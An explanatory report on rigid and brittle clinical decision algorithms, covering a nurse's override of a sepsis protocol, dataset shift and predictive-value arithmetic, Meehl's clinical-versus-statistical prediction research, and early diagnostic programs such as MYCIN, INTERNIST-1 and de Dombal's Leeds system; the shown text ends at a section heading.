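# Rigid and brittle decision algorithms in clinical care

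## What makes a clinical algorithm rigid or brittle

A clinical decision system is software that turns patient data into a score, alert, diagnosis or recommendation that affects care. The simplest systems add up points for age, blood pressure and a few laboratory results. Others are statistical models that draw on thousands of entries in a patient's electronic record, neural networks that classify X-rays, or language models that answer a doctor's question. Research goes back to 1954, when statistical formulas were first compared with clinicians, and every generation of system since has shown two weaknesses, rigidity and brittleness. A system is rigid when it applies the same rule to a patient whose circumstances make it wrong, with no effective way to make an exception or change the rule. A system is brittle when its accuracy drops sharply in conditions that differ from those it was built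 for.

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case of rigidity at the bedside. Adam Hart, a nurse for 14 years at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs early treatment. The charge nurse told Hart to take her to a room immediately, check her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart examined her and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were not keeping up, and he warned that her body might not clear the usual large volume of fluid, which could then collect in her lungs. The charge nurse pointed to the alert and repeated the instruction. Hart refused. A physician who overheard them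 ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid, averting what Hart believed could have become a life-threatening complication.

A hospital spokesperson would not comment on a specific case, but said the hospital sees AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes, the expertise and judgment of our care teams". The article places the episode only "a few years" earlier, so the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) lists it under the article's publication date, 17 February 2026.

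This is one nurse's recollection, so it isn't evidence of how often such things happen. Nothing in the account suggests that the flag was wrong, and the woman may have had sepsis. The danger came at the next step, when a protocol called for fluids because sepsis was possible and a supervisor treated that instruction as binding.

### From patient data to action

Staff record a patient's measurements, and a model combines them into a score, often a probability. A score above a set threshold triggers an alert, which leads to some action. Rules can become rigid at several of these steps, and the data they all depend on can change.

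A clinical algorithm's inputs are laboratory results, images, billing codes and notes, never the disease itself. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) points out that the core event in a heart attack is the sudden death of heart muscle, which nobody observes directly in ordinary practice. Which data exist, and when, depends on the instruments, staff, local habits and financial incentives. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine, lists the ways these data can change, and its supplement gives the evidence for each. One study in the supplement found that for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order mattered more in a predictive model than the result did. A doctor who orders a test at three in the morning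 is usually worried. If the hospital then adds that test to a routine bundle, the order is no longer a sign of worry, and the model's scores can rise for patients who are no sicker than before.

People choose the threshold at which a model raises an alert. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto chooses one, using a hypothetical project with 930 cases over ten months. At a threshold of 0.192, the model raises 494 alerts and catches 154 of the 205 patients who have the outcome. At 0.586, it raises only 72 alerts, more than half of them correct, but misses 166 of the 205. If the alert recommends a palliative care consultation and specialists are scarce, the clinical team may prefer the higher threshold. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* (2026) also ties the threshold to intensive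 care beds and staffing, so a threshold that works well in one hospital may be a poor choice in another.

A threshold also sets the relative weight of false positives and false negatives. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Experts often recommend a threshold of 10% for advanced surgery, which means accepting the surgery for up to nine women with benign tumours for every woman with a malignant one. Discussions with clinicians from different countries produced thresholds from 5% (19 unnecessary operations per necessary one) to 40% (three for every two). On this view, the right weight can vary with the patient, her preferences, the health system and even the clinician. Software with a single built-in threshold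 applies the same weight to everybody, however accurate its probabilities are.

The last step, from alert to action, can leave more or less to the clinician. Amusa, Okunola and colleagues (2026) reviewed deployments published between 2010 and 2025 in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*. A dashboard shows a score to anyone who chooses to look, while a pop-up blocks the screen until the clinician acknowledges it. Some sepsis alerts link to a set of treatment orders, which the clinician launches by ticking a box, and others let a nurse page a whole team to the bedside. A few outputs take effect without a clinician, as with software mentioned by Yan and colleagues that reorders the queue of scans waiting for a radiologist. These arrangements become rigid only when the person expected to act on the output has no practical way to refuse, whether because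 of the software, a written policy or, as in Hart's case, an instruction from a superior.

### Rigidity without brittleness, and the reverse

A sepsis score could predict equally well in every hospital in the country and still lead to the wrong treatment for a woman on dialysis. Raising its average accuracy would not help her. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) argues more generally that no rule works for everyone, however good it is, so someone has to decide what happens to the people it does not fit. The paper draws a comparison with American criminal law, where mandatory minimum sentences removed the judge's discretion. The Supreme Court ruled them out for capital cases, where a wrongly applied rule could end a life. The parallel with medicine is imperfect, because taking time to consider an exception can also kill a patient. Still, it suggests that the case for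 discretion is strongest where the potential harm is greatest.

A sepsis alert used at the University of Michigan Hospital was brittle but not rigid. The alert was widely adopted and came from Epic Systems, a vendor of electronic health records. In April 2020 the coronavirus pandemic changed the hospital's patient population, which changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, and the model began to produce spurious alerts. The hospital's clinical AI committee had the authority to take the model out of use and did so, according to Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chairs the committee.

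A system can fail in this way without moving to a new hospital. *Validation is not enough* (2026) followed several deployed systems within one institution and found that all of them drifted materially from their validation performance, although their parameters, inputs and intended use had stayed the same. Lasko and colleagues therefore define a "site" as a location in time as well as space. They also describe how performance recovers at a second hospital when developers add data from it, but can be nearly random again at a third.

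### Measures of accuracy

Three common measures depend on the threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, which is what a nurse looking at an alert most needs to know. In the Toronto example, moving from the lower to the higher threshold reduced sensitivity from 75% to 19% and increased positive predictive value from 31% to 54%.

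The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures discrimination, which is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the outcome higher than a random patient without it. It needs no threshold. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. When researchers tested ADNEX on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, its AUROC was 0.91, meaning that it would give a random woman with a malignant tumour a higher risk than a random woman with a benign one about 91% of the time.

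Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (2026), a review of risk scores in cardiac surgery, reports that studies of machine learning models omit calibration more often than any other performance measure. In a thought experiment, Van Calster and colleagues divide every ADNEX probability by 100. The ranking stays the same, so the AUROC is still 0.91, but a woman almost certain to have cancer now gets a risk below 1%, and a clinician following the model would advise against advanced surgery. They conclude that no AUROC value is high enough to label a model "useful".

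Each of these figures describes a model's performance on a particular set of patients. External validation tests the finished model on patients from another place or time, and Amusa and colleagues cite a systematic review in which only about 10% of clinical prediction models had been externally validated. Performance can drop considerably in these tests. One model in the Finlayson supplement predicted outcomes in rheumatoid arthritis with an AUROC of 0.91 at the university hospital that supplied its data, but 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital, which serves patients regardless of their ability to pay.

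### Three kinds of shift

Most such losses result from distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to build a system and the data it receives in use. Finlayson and colleagues group the causes by whether they arise in technology, in the population and setting, or in people's behaviour. Statisticians classify shifts by which probability has changed. Here, x denotes a patient's features and y the outcome. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) give the usual definitions in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*.

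Covariate shift is a change in p(x), the mix of patient features. For example, an urban hospital that acquires rural primary care practices will start to admit a different population. The link between features and disease may stay the same, but the model now scores more patients of a kind that was rare in its training data.

Prevalence shift is a change in p(y), how common the outcome is. The letter's example is a model for reading chest X-rays that generalised poorly across hospitals with different rates and types of pneumonia. (Image models can also fail through shortcuts, features such as the make of the scanner that predict the answer in the training data but have no stable link to the disease.)

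Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), the probability of the outcome given the features. For example, older tests for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle into the blood, were positive almost exclusively in heart attacks. Newer, more sensitive tests can be positive in a variety of conditions, so the same record entry, "troponin detected", now indicates a lower probability of a heart attack.

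Real events rarely fit just one category. In Michigan, the pandemic changed both the patients and the meaning of a fever. Changes in record-keeping can also alter the data. When the US government introduced new sepsis codes and payment groups, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, and the reported death rate among sepsis patients fell. A change in what doctors wrote down is a more likely explanation than a sudden wave of milder infections. Recorded diagnoses also shifted when American hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, the standard list of diagnostic codes. In insurance claims from more than 18 million adults, the apparent prevalence of one in six diagnostic categories changed by more than 20% at the switch. Fernández-Narro and colleagues looked for the effect in the records of over 40,000 patients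 at a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. They trained models to predict death in hospital on each year's data and tested them on every other year's. The data fell into two clusters, before and after the new codes, and the change was associated with worse performance.

### The same alert in two hospitals

A change in prevalence can do harm even when an alert's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, because more of its alerts are false when the condition is rarer. For example, if an alert has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, about 47% of the patients it flags have the condition in a hospital where the prevalence is 10%, but only about 14% do in a hospital where it is 2%.

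| Per 1,000 patients | 10% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts (80% of those) | 80 | 16 |
| Do not have the condition | 900 | 980 |
| False alerts (10% of those) | 90 | 98 |
| All alerts | 170 | 114 |
| Positive predictive value | 80/170 = 47% | 16/114 = 14% |

The general formula is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

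The algorithm is the same at both hospitals, and its AUROC could be too, but staff at the first hospital answer about two alerts for each real case, while staff at the second answer about seven. Sensitivity and specificity describe p(x|y), where x is the alert and y is the disease, and positive predictive value is p(y|x). Bayes' theorem connects them through the prevalence, p(y), so a change in prevalence alters p(y|x) even when the disease produces the same signs. It therefore makes sense to reserve the term "concept shift" for cases where the link between signs and disease has itself changed.

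The range can be far wider than in this example. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) quotes figures from Germany's public health institute for a rapid coronavirus test with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity. The test's positive predictive value is 81.6% when one person in ten is infected and 2.0% when five in 10,000 are.

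Holding sensitivity and specificity constant is a simplification. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (2021) treats both as stable for practical purposes but acknowledges that they can vary with the population. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (2016) emphasizes this variation more. A test that specialists developed on patients with suspected disease will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity when family doctors use it for screening. The real alert in the second hospital might therefore miss more sick patients and raise fewer false alarms than the table shows.

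Clinicians do not reliably make the correction in their heads. Hefter and colleagues gave eight problems of this type to 30 physicians and 56 students, and between 65% and 93% of participants got each problem wrong. The physicians' scores, which also took account of confidence, were not significantly better than the students', though specialists and senior physicians outscored junior ones. The sample was small, and the problems used percentages, which people find harder than counts of patients. However, hospital software and test manuals often use percentages too.

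### Clinical judgement

Paul Meehl, the American psychologist who set off the debate over formulas and clinicians in 1954, defined clinical judgement as an informal, subjective and non-quantitative way of combining observations, according to *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* (2021). In this report, clinical judgement means weighing a case without a fixed formula and with freedom to seek more information. That freedom was decisive in Henderson, where Hart examined the woman and found a catheter. His refusal was an override, a clinician's decision to act against a system's output. It rested on what Meehl called a broken-leg case, a rare and decisive fact that the formula does not include.

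Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that models will never have all the data a clinician has, such as how a patient walks or answers questions. Clinicians could record some of these observations for use in a formula, but many are never written down.

The same freedom makes judgement inconsistent. *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* (2014), on how psychiatrists estimate whether a patient will become violent, describes unstructured judgement as quick, flexible and tailored to the patient. But clinicians differ in how they structure it, and the same clinician may structure it differently from one patient to the next. Actuarial tools, which apply fixed, explicit rules, are more reliable and predict violence better.

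## 1954 to 2000: statistical formulas compared with clinicians

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl asked which of two ways of combining facts about a person leads to better predictions. One is clinical judgement, often reached in discussion with colleagues. The other is the statistical or actuarial method, which uses a formula or table that a clerk can apply. Both methods can use the same types of evidence. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, point out that a formula can include a psychiatrist's impression of a patient, and that a psychiatrist can consider a page of test scores.

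Meehl practised psychotherapy himself. Looking back on the book two years later, he wrote that clinicians have abilities that are almost impossible to duplicate, because they are organisms like their clients, but that straightforward prediction was a poor place to show them (Meehl, 1956).

### The studies in Meehl's book

The earliest comparison concerned parole. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published the outcomes of 3,000 parolees from three Illinois prisons. He took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as type of crime and length of sentence, and counted how many were favourable. Prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* gives the results for two of them, in extracts from Meehl's book. Their predictions of success on parole were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 76% for the count. Their predictions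 of failure were right only 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 69% for the count. The psychiatrists could also call a case doubtful, while the count produced a prediction for every prisoner.

A 1941 study by Wittman used a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Some items required a lot of interpretation, such as whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character, and Wittman used judgement to set the weights, based on earlier research. Hospital psychiatrists gave their own prognoses at a conference before treatment began. Based on the figures that Grove and Meehl reproduce, the scale was right for about 81% of the 343 patients and the psychiatrists for about 45%. The therapy staff also judged the outcomes, which probably made the psychiatrists look more accurate than they were.

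Theodore Sarbin's 1943 study of university grades had the cleanest design. A clerk predicted the first-term grades of 162 students at the University of Minnesota by putting their high school rank and aptitude test score into an equation derived from an earlier group of students. Five counsellors, four of them with doctorates, also made predictions, using the same two numbers along with personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. Despite this extra information, the counsellors' predictions did not correlate more strongly with actual grades than the clerk's did. For women, the correlation was 0.69 for the counsellors and 0.70 for the clerk, and for men it was 0.35 and 0.45. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 no relationship.)

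In 1954, Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies comparing statistical formulas with clinicians, depending on how strictly he chose them. In all but one, the formula roughly equalled or beat the clinician. Grove and Meehl later withdrew the exception because its statistics were inflated and it should have counted as a tie. Nearly all the studies concerned predictions of success in training, a return to crime or recovery from a major psychosis, and Meehl thought in 1954 that it was too early to generalise broadly.

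### From 20 studies to 136

The book prompted many new comparisons. In 1989 Meehl, the psychologist Robyn Dawes and the neuropsychologist David Faust reviewed the research in the journal *Science*. By then there were nearly 100 comparisons, and the statistical method had equalled or surpassed clinicians in almost all of them. They wrote that in a fair comparison, both sides must work from the same data and the formula must be tested on cases not used to build it. In a 1993 chapter, *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl listed ten areas in which statistical prediction had done better.

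The most thorough count is a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000). They searched for every English-language study since the 1920s that compared human judgement with a mechanical procedure in predicting health or behaviour. "Mechanical" means any method that gives the same output for the same data, from a single cut-off to a computer program. They found 136 studies with 617 comparisons. Many of the studies were medical, and the human judges ranged from people with no relevant experience to medical subspecialists.

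The researchers converted hit rates and correlations to a common scale on which zero means equal accuracy. They took the median difference within each study and treated anything smaller than 0.1 as a tie. A difference of 0.1 is roughly the gap between a clinician who is right 50% of the time and a formula that is right 60%. Grove and Meehl report that the formula was more accurate in 64 studies, tied in 64 and less accurate in 8.

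Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula was substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and the clinician in 6% to 16%. The formula's advantage held across types of task and judge, and medicine did not stand out as an exception. The eight studies in which clinicians did better did not cluster in any field or over-represent physicians. Grove and Meehl attributed those eight results to chance and to the extra information that clinicians often had. This is plausible for the group as a whole, but it does not establish why clinicians did better in any particular study.

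Almost half of the comparisons were ties, so the evidence does not show that a formula usually outperforms a clinician by a useful margin. Grove and Meehl count ties in the formula's favour because formulas are generally cheaper. Meehl estimated that a decision made by case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost at least 12 times as much as one made by a supervised clerk using a formula. The cost argument is weaker when the software is expensive, and Grove and Meehl acknowledge that a clinician can be cheaper than a commercial service that interprets personality tests.

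### Why a simple formula is hard to beat

A clinician may score two identical patients differently, whereas a formula gives them the same score. Grove and Meehl suspect that this accounts for much of the disagreement between clinicians and formulas. People weight the facts imperfectly and apply those weights inconsistently.

In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) fitted a linear formula, a weighted sum of the available facts, to a judge's own ratings instead of to the patients' true diagnoses. The resulting model uses the judge's weights but applies them consistently. Goldberg modeled 29 clinical psychologists who had used personality test profiles to distinguish psychotic from neurotic patients. The models were generally more accurate than the psychologists themselves, even on new cases.

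This sounds paradoxical, because the model knows nothing that the judge does not. The arithmetic of correlation explains it. Let R be the correlation between the judge's ratings and the model's, and m the correlation between the model's ratings and the truth. The judge's ratings also contain a part that the model does not reproduce, and e is the correlation between that leftover part and the truth. Then:

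judge's accuracy = R × m + √(1 − R²) × e

Suppose that R is 0.8 and m is 0.4. If the leftover part is pure inconsistency, e is zero and the judge's accuracy is 0.32, compared with 0.40 for the model. The judge matches the model only if e reaches about 0.13, which requires the judge's departures from their usual policy to contain real information about the patient. Sometimes they do, as when a clinician has a rare insight, but in Goldberg's data they usually contained too little to make up for the inconsistency.

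In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) examined how much the weights in a linear model matter. He called a model "proper" if its weights are the best possible for predicting the outcome, and "improper" if the weights come from another source, such as intuition or a model of a judge. The simplest improper model gives every predictor the same weight. Dawes found that even improper models did better than clinical intuition when both the predictors and the outcome were numerical.

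They can do so because sums with different weights tend to rank people in much the same order. If two measures on the same scale have a correlation of 0.3, a score that counts the first twice as heavily as the second has a correlation of 0.97 with a score that counts them equally. Choosing relevant measures and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the prediction matter most, and experts are often good at both. Better weights still help, as weighted formulas did better than plain sums in the meta-analysis.

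In one study in Meehl's book, skilled readers observed clients well but could not combine their observations into a valid prediction. They rated several fairly complex factors from the notes of each client's first interview, and a crude index of these ratings had a correlation of 0.52 with clients' later progress in 47 new cases. When the same readers predicted progress directly from the same notes, their predictions had no validity and they did not agree with one another.

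Clinicians often get poor feedback on their judgments, which makes it hard to improve with practice. A doctor who admits a patient never learns what would have happened at home, and many patients go elsewhere before the outcome is known. Memory adds to the problem because, as the economist William Stanley Jevons observed in a line Grove and Meehl quote, people "mark where they hit, and not where they miss". In the meta-analysis, clinicians' experience and length of training made little difference to their accuracy compared with the formula's.

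### Objections and replies

Most of the 136 studies gave the clinician all of the formula's data and more, and none gave the formula more than the clinician, although some critics complained that clinicians were restricted to the formula's data. Clinicians did relatively worse when the data included an interview. But having more data is different from being free to look for what is missing. Sarbin's counsellors could not order another test or go and look, as Hart did. The studies are therefore a good test of how well people combine information, but a much weaker test of how well they gather it.

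A second complaint was that some of the early studies tested a formula on the same people whose data had set its weights, which makes any formula look better than it is. Meehl raised this himself, but noted that the bias was partly offset because only seven of the studies with several predictors used efficient statistical weights, while eight relied on judgement or other crude methods. Sarbin avoided the problem by using a new class of students, but they were at the same university. Testing a formula on new people from the same population gives little evidence of how it will do in a different one.

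Some clinicians feared that a published formula would not work in their own clinic. Grove and Meehl replied that a formula 20% more accurate than clinicians in several studies could lose 10% in a new clinic and still be more accurate. They added that local staff also trained elsewhere, so the "equation" in a clinician's head has the same problem. They also said a clinic can check the formula by having someone count its hits and misses over a few hundred cases.

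The last suggestion is the strongest part of the reply. The rest depends on the size of the loss, and Grove and Meehl assumed that the new patients were not extremely unlike the old ones. The loss can be large, as it was for the rheumatoid arthritis model at a safety-net hospital. Equal weights offer some protection when the ideal weights differ between two places, but none when the meaning of a predictor changes, as it did for troponin when the tests became more sensitive.

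Meehl also worried that averages could hide a few excellent clinicians, since only five of the studies he reviewed reported results for each clinician separately. In a 1936 comparison at Harvard, the formula predicted students' grades better than two of three members of the dean's office. The third did better than the formula, but the difference was too small to be significant. Because a judge could come top by luck, Meehl wanted studies that followed the same people over time to see whether the good ones stayed good.

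Other clinicians said they used both methods, so there was no need to choose. Grove and Meehl replied that this works only when the methods agree. If a formula predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the admissions committee predicts the opposite, the school cannot both admit and reject him.

The objection most relevant to rigidity is that statistics describe groups, while a clinician treats one person. Grove and Meehl replied that a patient facing surgery would rightly want to know how often the operation works, and would not accept "you are unique" as an answer. They conceded that the objection points to a real difficulty, because every patient belongs to many groups and each group has its own probability. Meehl used himself as an example. A damaged heart valve raises a 75-year-old man's chance of dying within the year, and a daily five-mile walk lowers it. Narrower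 groups fit the person better but contain fewer people to learn from. Ten yes-or-no facts already divide patients into 1,024 groups, so every formula has to leave some facts out.

### The broken leg

In 1954 Meehl used a hypothetical case to illustrate the problem of facts that a formula leaves out. A sociologist has an equation that predicts whether people will go to the cinema on a given night, and it gives Professor X a high probability of going on Friday (0.90 in the book, 0.84 in the 1996 retelling). If the sociologist then learns that the professor broke his leg a few days ago and is immobile in a hip cast, it would be absurd to rely on the equation's prediction.

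No one would have thought to include a broken leg in the equation, because so few people have one on any given Friday. Grove and Meehl argue that such facts matter even though they are rare. A mistake matters to the patient who suffers it, and there may be so many different rare facts that a sizable share of patients have at least one.

They were much less willing to let clinicians use the story as a general licence to overrule formulas. The hip cast is a special case because it is almost certain that the cast is there, which anyone can see, and that it limits walking, which everyone accepts. A parole board that overrules a formula because a prisoner seems to have changed has neither kind of certainty. By this test, Hart's objection in Henderson was closer to the hip cast than to the parole board, because the catheter was in plain sight and the danger was ordinary physiology, although the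 harm was not certain.

### The arithmetic of overriding

Whether clinicians' overrides help overall depends on how often the formula is wrong in the cases they choose. Suppose a formula makes a yes-or-no decision for each of 1,000 patients and is right for 800. A clinician reverses 100 of the decisions, and each reversal either corrects an error or introduces one.

| | 100 reversals at random | 100 reversals, 70 of them real errors |
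|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 800 | 800 |
| Errors corrected | +20 | +70 |
| Correct decisions spoiled | −80 | −30 |
| Correct after | 740 (74%) | 840 (84%) |

In general, if a is the formula's accuracy, r the share of decisions reversed and q the share of those reversals in which the formula was wrong:

accuracy after overriding = a + r × (2q − 1)

Reversals therefore raise accuracy only when q is above one half, meaning that the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases reversed. The formula in the example is wrong in 20% of all cases, so the clinician must find a group in which errors are more than two and a half times as common as they are overall. If the formula were right 95% of the time, errors in that group would have to be more than ten times as common.

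Grove and Meehl argued that if clinicians were right more often than not when they disagreed with the formula, they would be more accurate than it overall. Studies show that they are not, so they must be wrong in these disagreements at least as often as they are right. Grove and Meehl first concluded from this that broken-leg overrides tend to be mistaken.

That goes too far, as they went on to explain, because many disagreements involve no special fact and come from the clinician weighting the ordinary facts badly or inconsistently. Good overrides could be hidden among these disagreements. Suppose that 20 of the 100 reversals rest on a clear broken leg and the formula is wrong in 18 of them, while the other 80 have no such basis and the formula is wrong in only 24. Together, the 100 reversals reduce accuracy from 80% to 78.4%. If the clinician made only the 20 clear reversals, accuracy would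 rise to 81.6%. If a hospital blocked only those 20, it would fall to 76.8%.

They advised following the formula in general and overruling it only for something as clear-cut as a broken leg. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested whether such overrides improve predictions. Experiments with clinicians and AI have since examined this question. The nearest evidence in Meehl's book came from 14 counsellors who predicted the grades of 543 students. Counsellors who saw the formula's prediction before making their own tended to be less accurate than the formula alone, although the result was of borderline significance. Seeing the formula's figures did help the counsellors who were poor predictors, who became as accurate as the good ones.

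The one-half rule also treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they seldom are in medicine. The 10% threshold for ovarian surgery implies that missing a cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation. Surgeons who overrule "benign" results and operate therefore do more good than harm if more than one in ten of those women have cancer. Overruling "malignant" results is justified only if more than nine in ten of the tumours are benign. Some decisions also have more than two options, as in Henderson, where the physician found a third option, dopamine.

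## 1970 to 1995: the first diagnostic programs and why they did not travel

Most of the formulas in Meehl's comparisons predicted a single outcome, such as a student's grades or a return to crime. In the 1970s researchers began to write programs that chose among many possible diagnoses or recommended a treatment. Some teams wrote down experts' reasoning as rules, while others calculated probabilities from counts of how often each symptom occurred in each disease. Several of these programs did as well as hospital doctors in their developers' own tests, but none came into wide use.

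### MYCIN's rules

A team at Stanford University began MYCIN in the early 1970s to help doctors choose antibiotics for serious infections. It was an expert system, a program that applies knowledge taken from human specialists. MYCIN held this knowledge as several hundred if-then rules, such as this one, given here in plain English:

IF the organism is Gram-negative (on a standard staining test), and it is rod-shaped, and it grows without oxygen,
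THEN there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

The program worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it searched for rules whose conclusion was an organism's identity, then for rules that could establish those rules' conditions. When no rule could supply a fact, it prompted the doctor to enter it.

The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true) that the experts chose by judgement. If the conditions were themselves uncertain, the program multiplied the rule's factor by that of the least certain condition. A doctor who was only 0.8 sure that the organism grew without oxygen would reduce the rule's contribution to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. When two rules supported the same conclusion with factors a and b, the program combined them:

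combined certainty = a + b × (1 − a)

Factors of 0.6 and 0.4 therefore give 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.76. The second rule closes 40% of the remaining gap to certainty, and the order of the rules makes no difference. The method is simple and needs no patient data, but it treats the two rules as separate evidence, so it counts a fact twice if both rest on it.

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked the cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN prescribed treatment for each case from a written summary, and so did five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student, all using the same summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually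 received, shuffled the ten prescriptions for each case and sent them to eight specialists elsewhere, who did not know that one prescriber was a computer.

The eight judges rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the Stanford specialists, 45% for the resident and 30% for the student. MYCIN also prescribed treatment that covered the organism responsible in all ten cases, as did three of the five specialists.

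This was a fair but small test of a hard task. The best specialist scored 62.5%, only two favourable ratings out of 80 behind MYCIN. The judges also disagreed. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, four of them prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN did, while the other four wanted a second drug and marked MYCIN's answer unacceptable. All the prescribers worked from a summary that somebody else had prepared, so the study did not test whether a busy doctor could give the program the right facts. MYCIN never went into routine clinical use.

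### INTERNIST-1 and the whole of internal medicine

MYCIN dealt with a few kinds of infection, but at the University of Pittsburgh the physician Jack Myers and the computer scientist Harry Pople tried to build a diagnostic program for all of internal medicine. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes a knowledge base that had taken 15 person-years to build and covered more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings.

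The team rated how strongly each finding suggested a given disease and how often patients with that disease had it. They also rated how important it was to explain the finding in any patient. The program turned these ratings into points. Jaundice, for example, added only 4 points to alcoholic hepatitis because many other conditions cause it. Most patients with alcoholic hepatitis have a fever, so its absence subtracted 15 points. An important finding that the disease could not explain subtracted up to 40. The program then looked for competitors to the highest-scoring disease. It treated two diseases as competitors if together they explained no more of the findings than one of them did alone. Otherwise, the patient might have both.

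Miller and his co-authors tested INTERNIST-1 on 19 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* series that reprints difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital. The program found 25 of the 43 confirmed diagnoses, the hospital's clinicians found 28, and the experts who discussed the cases in print found 35. The developers concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use. It sometimes attributed findings to the wrong cause, could not explain its conclusions, and could not reason about anatomy or the order of events.

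### "Brittle" expert systems

By the mid-1980s, computer scientists were calling expert systems "brittle". They meant that a program could perform impressively on its own subject but fail abruptly just outside it, because it had no general knowledge. A standard example was MYCIN's response to cholera. If a user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, the program recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else, because it had no rule connecting the infection with diarrhoea. The antibiotic would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of fluid loss long before the course ended.

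The example shows that MYCIN had no way to detect that a case lay beyond its rules. Its recommendation looked the same as one for a disease that the rules covered well. A doctor would presumably know to replace the fluid, so the example does not show that MYCIN endangered anyone.

Extending the rules was slow. INTERNIST-1's knowledge base contained about 2,600 links between diseases and 6,500 relationships between findings, and somebody had to enter them all and keep them consistent. An early plan to sort diseases into a fixed hierarchy failed because some diseases belonged in two places. Infectious mononucleosis, for instance, affects both the liver and the lymph nodes. In *Research on Expert Systems* (1981), Bruce Buchanan, one of MYCIN's developers, listed acquiring knowledge and validating programs among the field's unfinished tasks.

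In this older sense, a program is "brittle" when its rules don't cover the subject at hand. The word now also describes a program that loses accuracy on diseases it does cover when the patients differ from those it was built on. The clearest early example was a program that used no expert rules.

### Bayes' rule at Leeds

Tim de Dombal, a surgeon at the University of Leeds, chose acute abdominal pain for his diagnostic program because it was common and had few likely causes, and surgery often revealed which one was right. The program considered seven possibilities, including appendicitis, gallbladder inflammation and "non-specific" pain, which has no identified cause and usually goes away. For each possibility, it took the share of earlier patients who had that condition and multiplied it by how often each of the new patient's findings occurred in the condition. It then rescaled the seven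 results to add up to 100%.

The team took its frequencies from records of real patients. When they substituted clinicians' estimates, the program did significantly worse, according to Hasman in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* (1999). They also dropped any question that different doctors interpreted differently. The multiplication is valid only if findings are independent within each disease. They often are not, so this method, too, can count evidence twice.

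Between January and December 1971 the team tested the program on 304 emergency patients at the General Infirmary in Leeds. A registrar, a surgeon in training, recorded the findings on first seeing each patient, and the clinical team did not see the program's diagnosis. The program's leading diagnosis was right in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior clinician to see each patient. The program identified 84 of 85 cases of appendicitis and wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in six patients with non-specific pain. The senior clinicians identified 75 of the cases and made the same error in 27 patients.

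Eight patients had conditions that were not on the program's list, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst. The program could only divide its probabilities among the seven listed conditions, and the team counted all eight cases as failures.

### One patient in two hospitals

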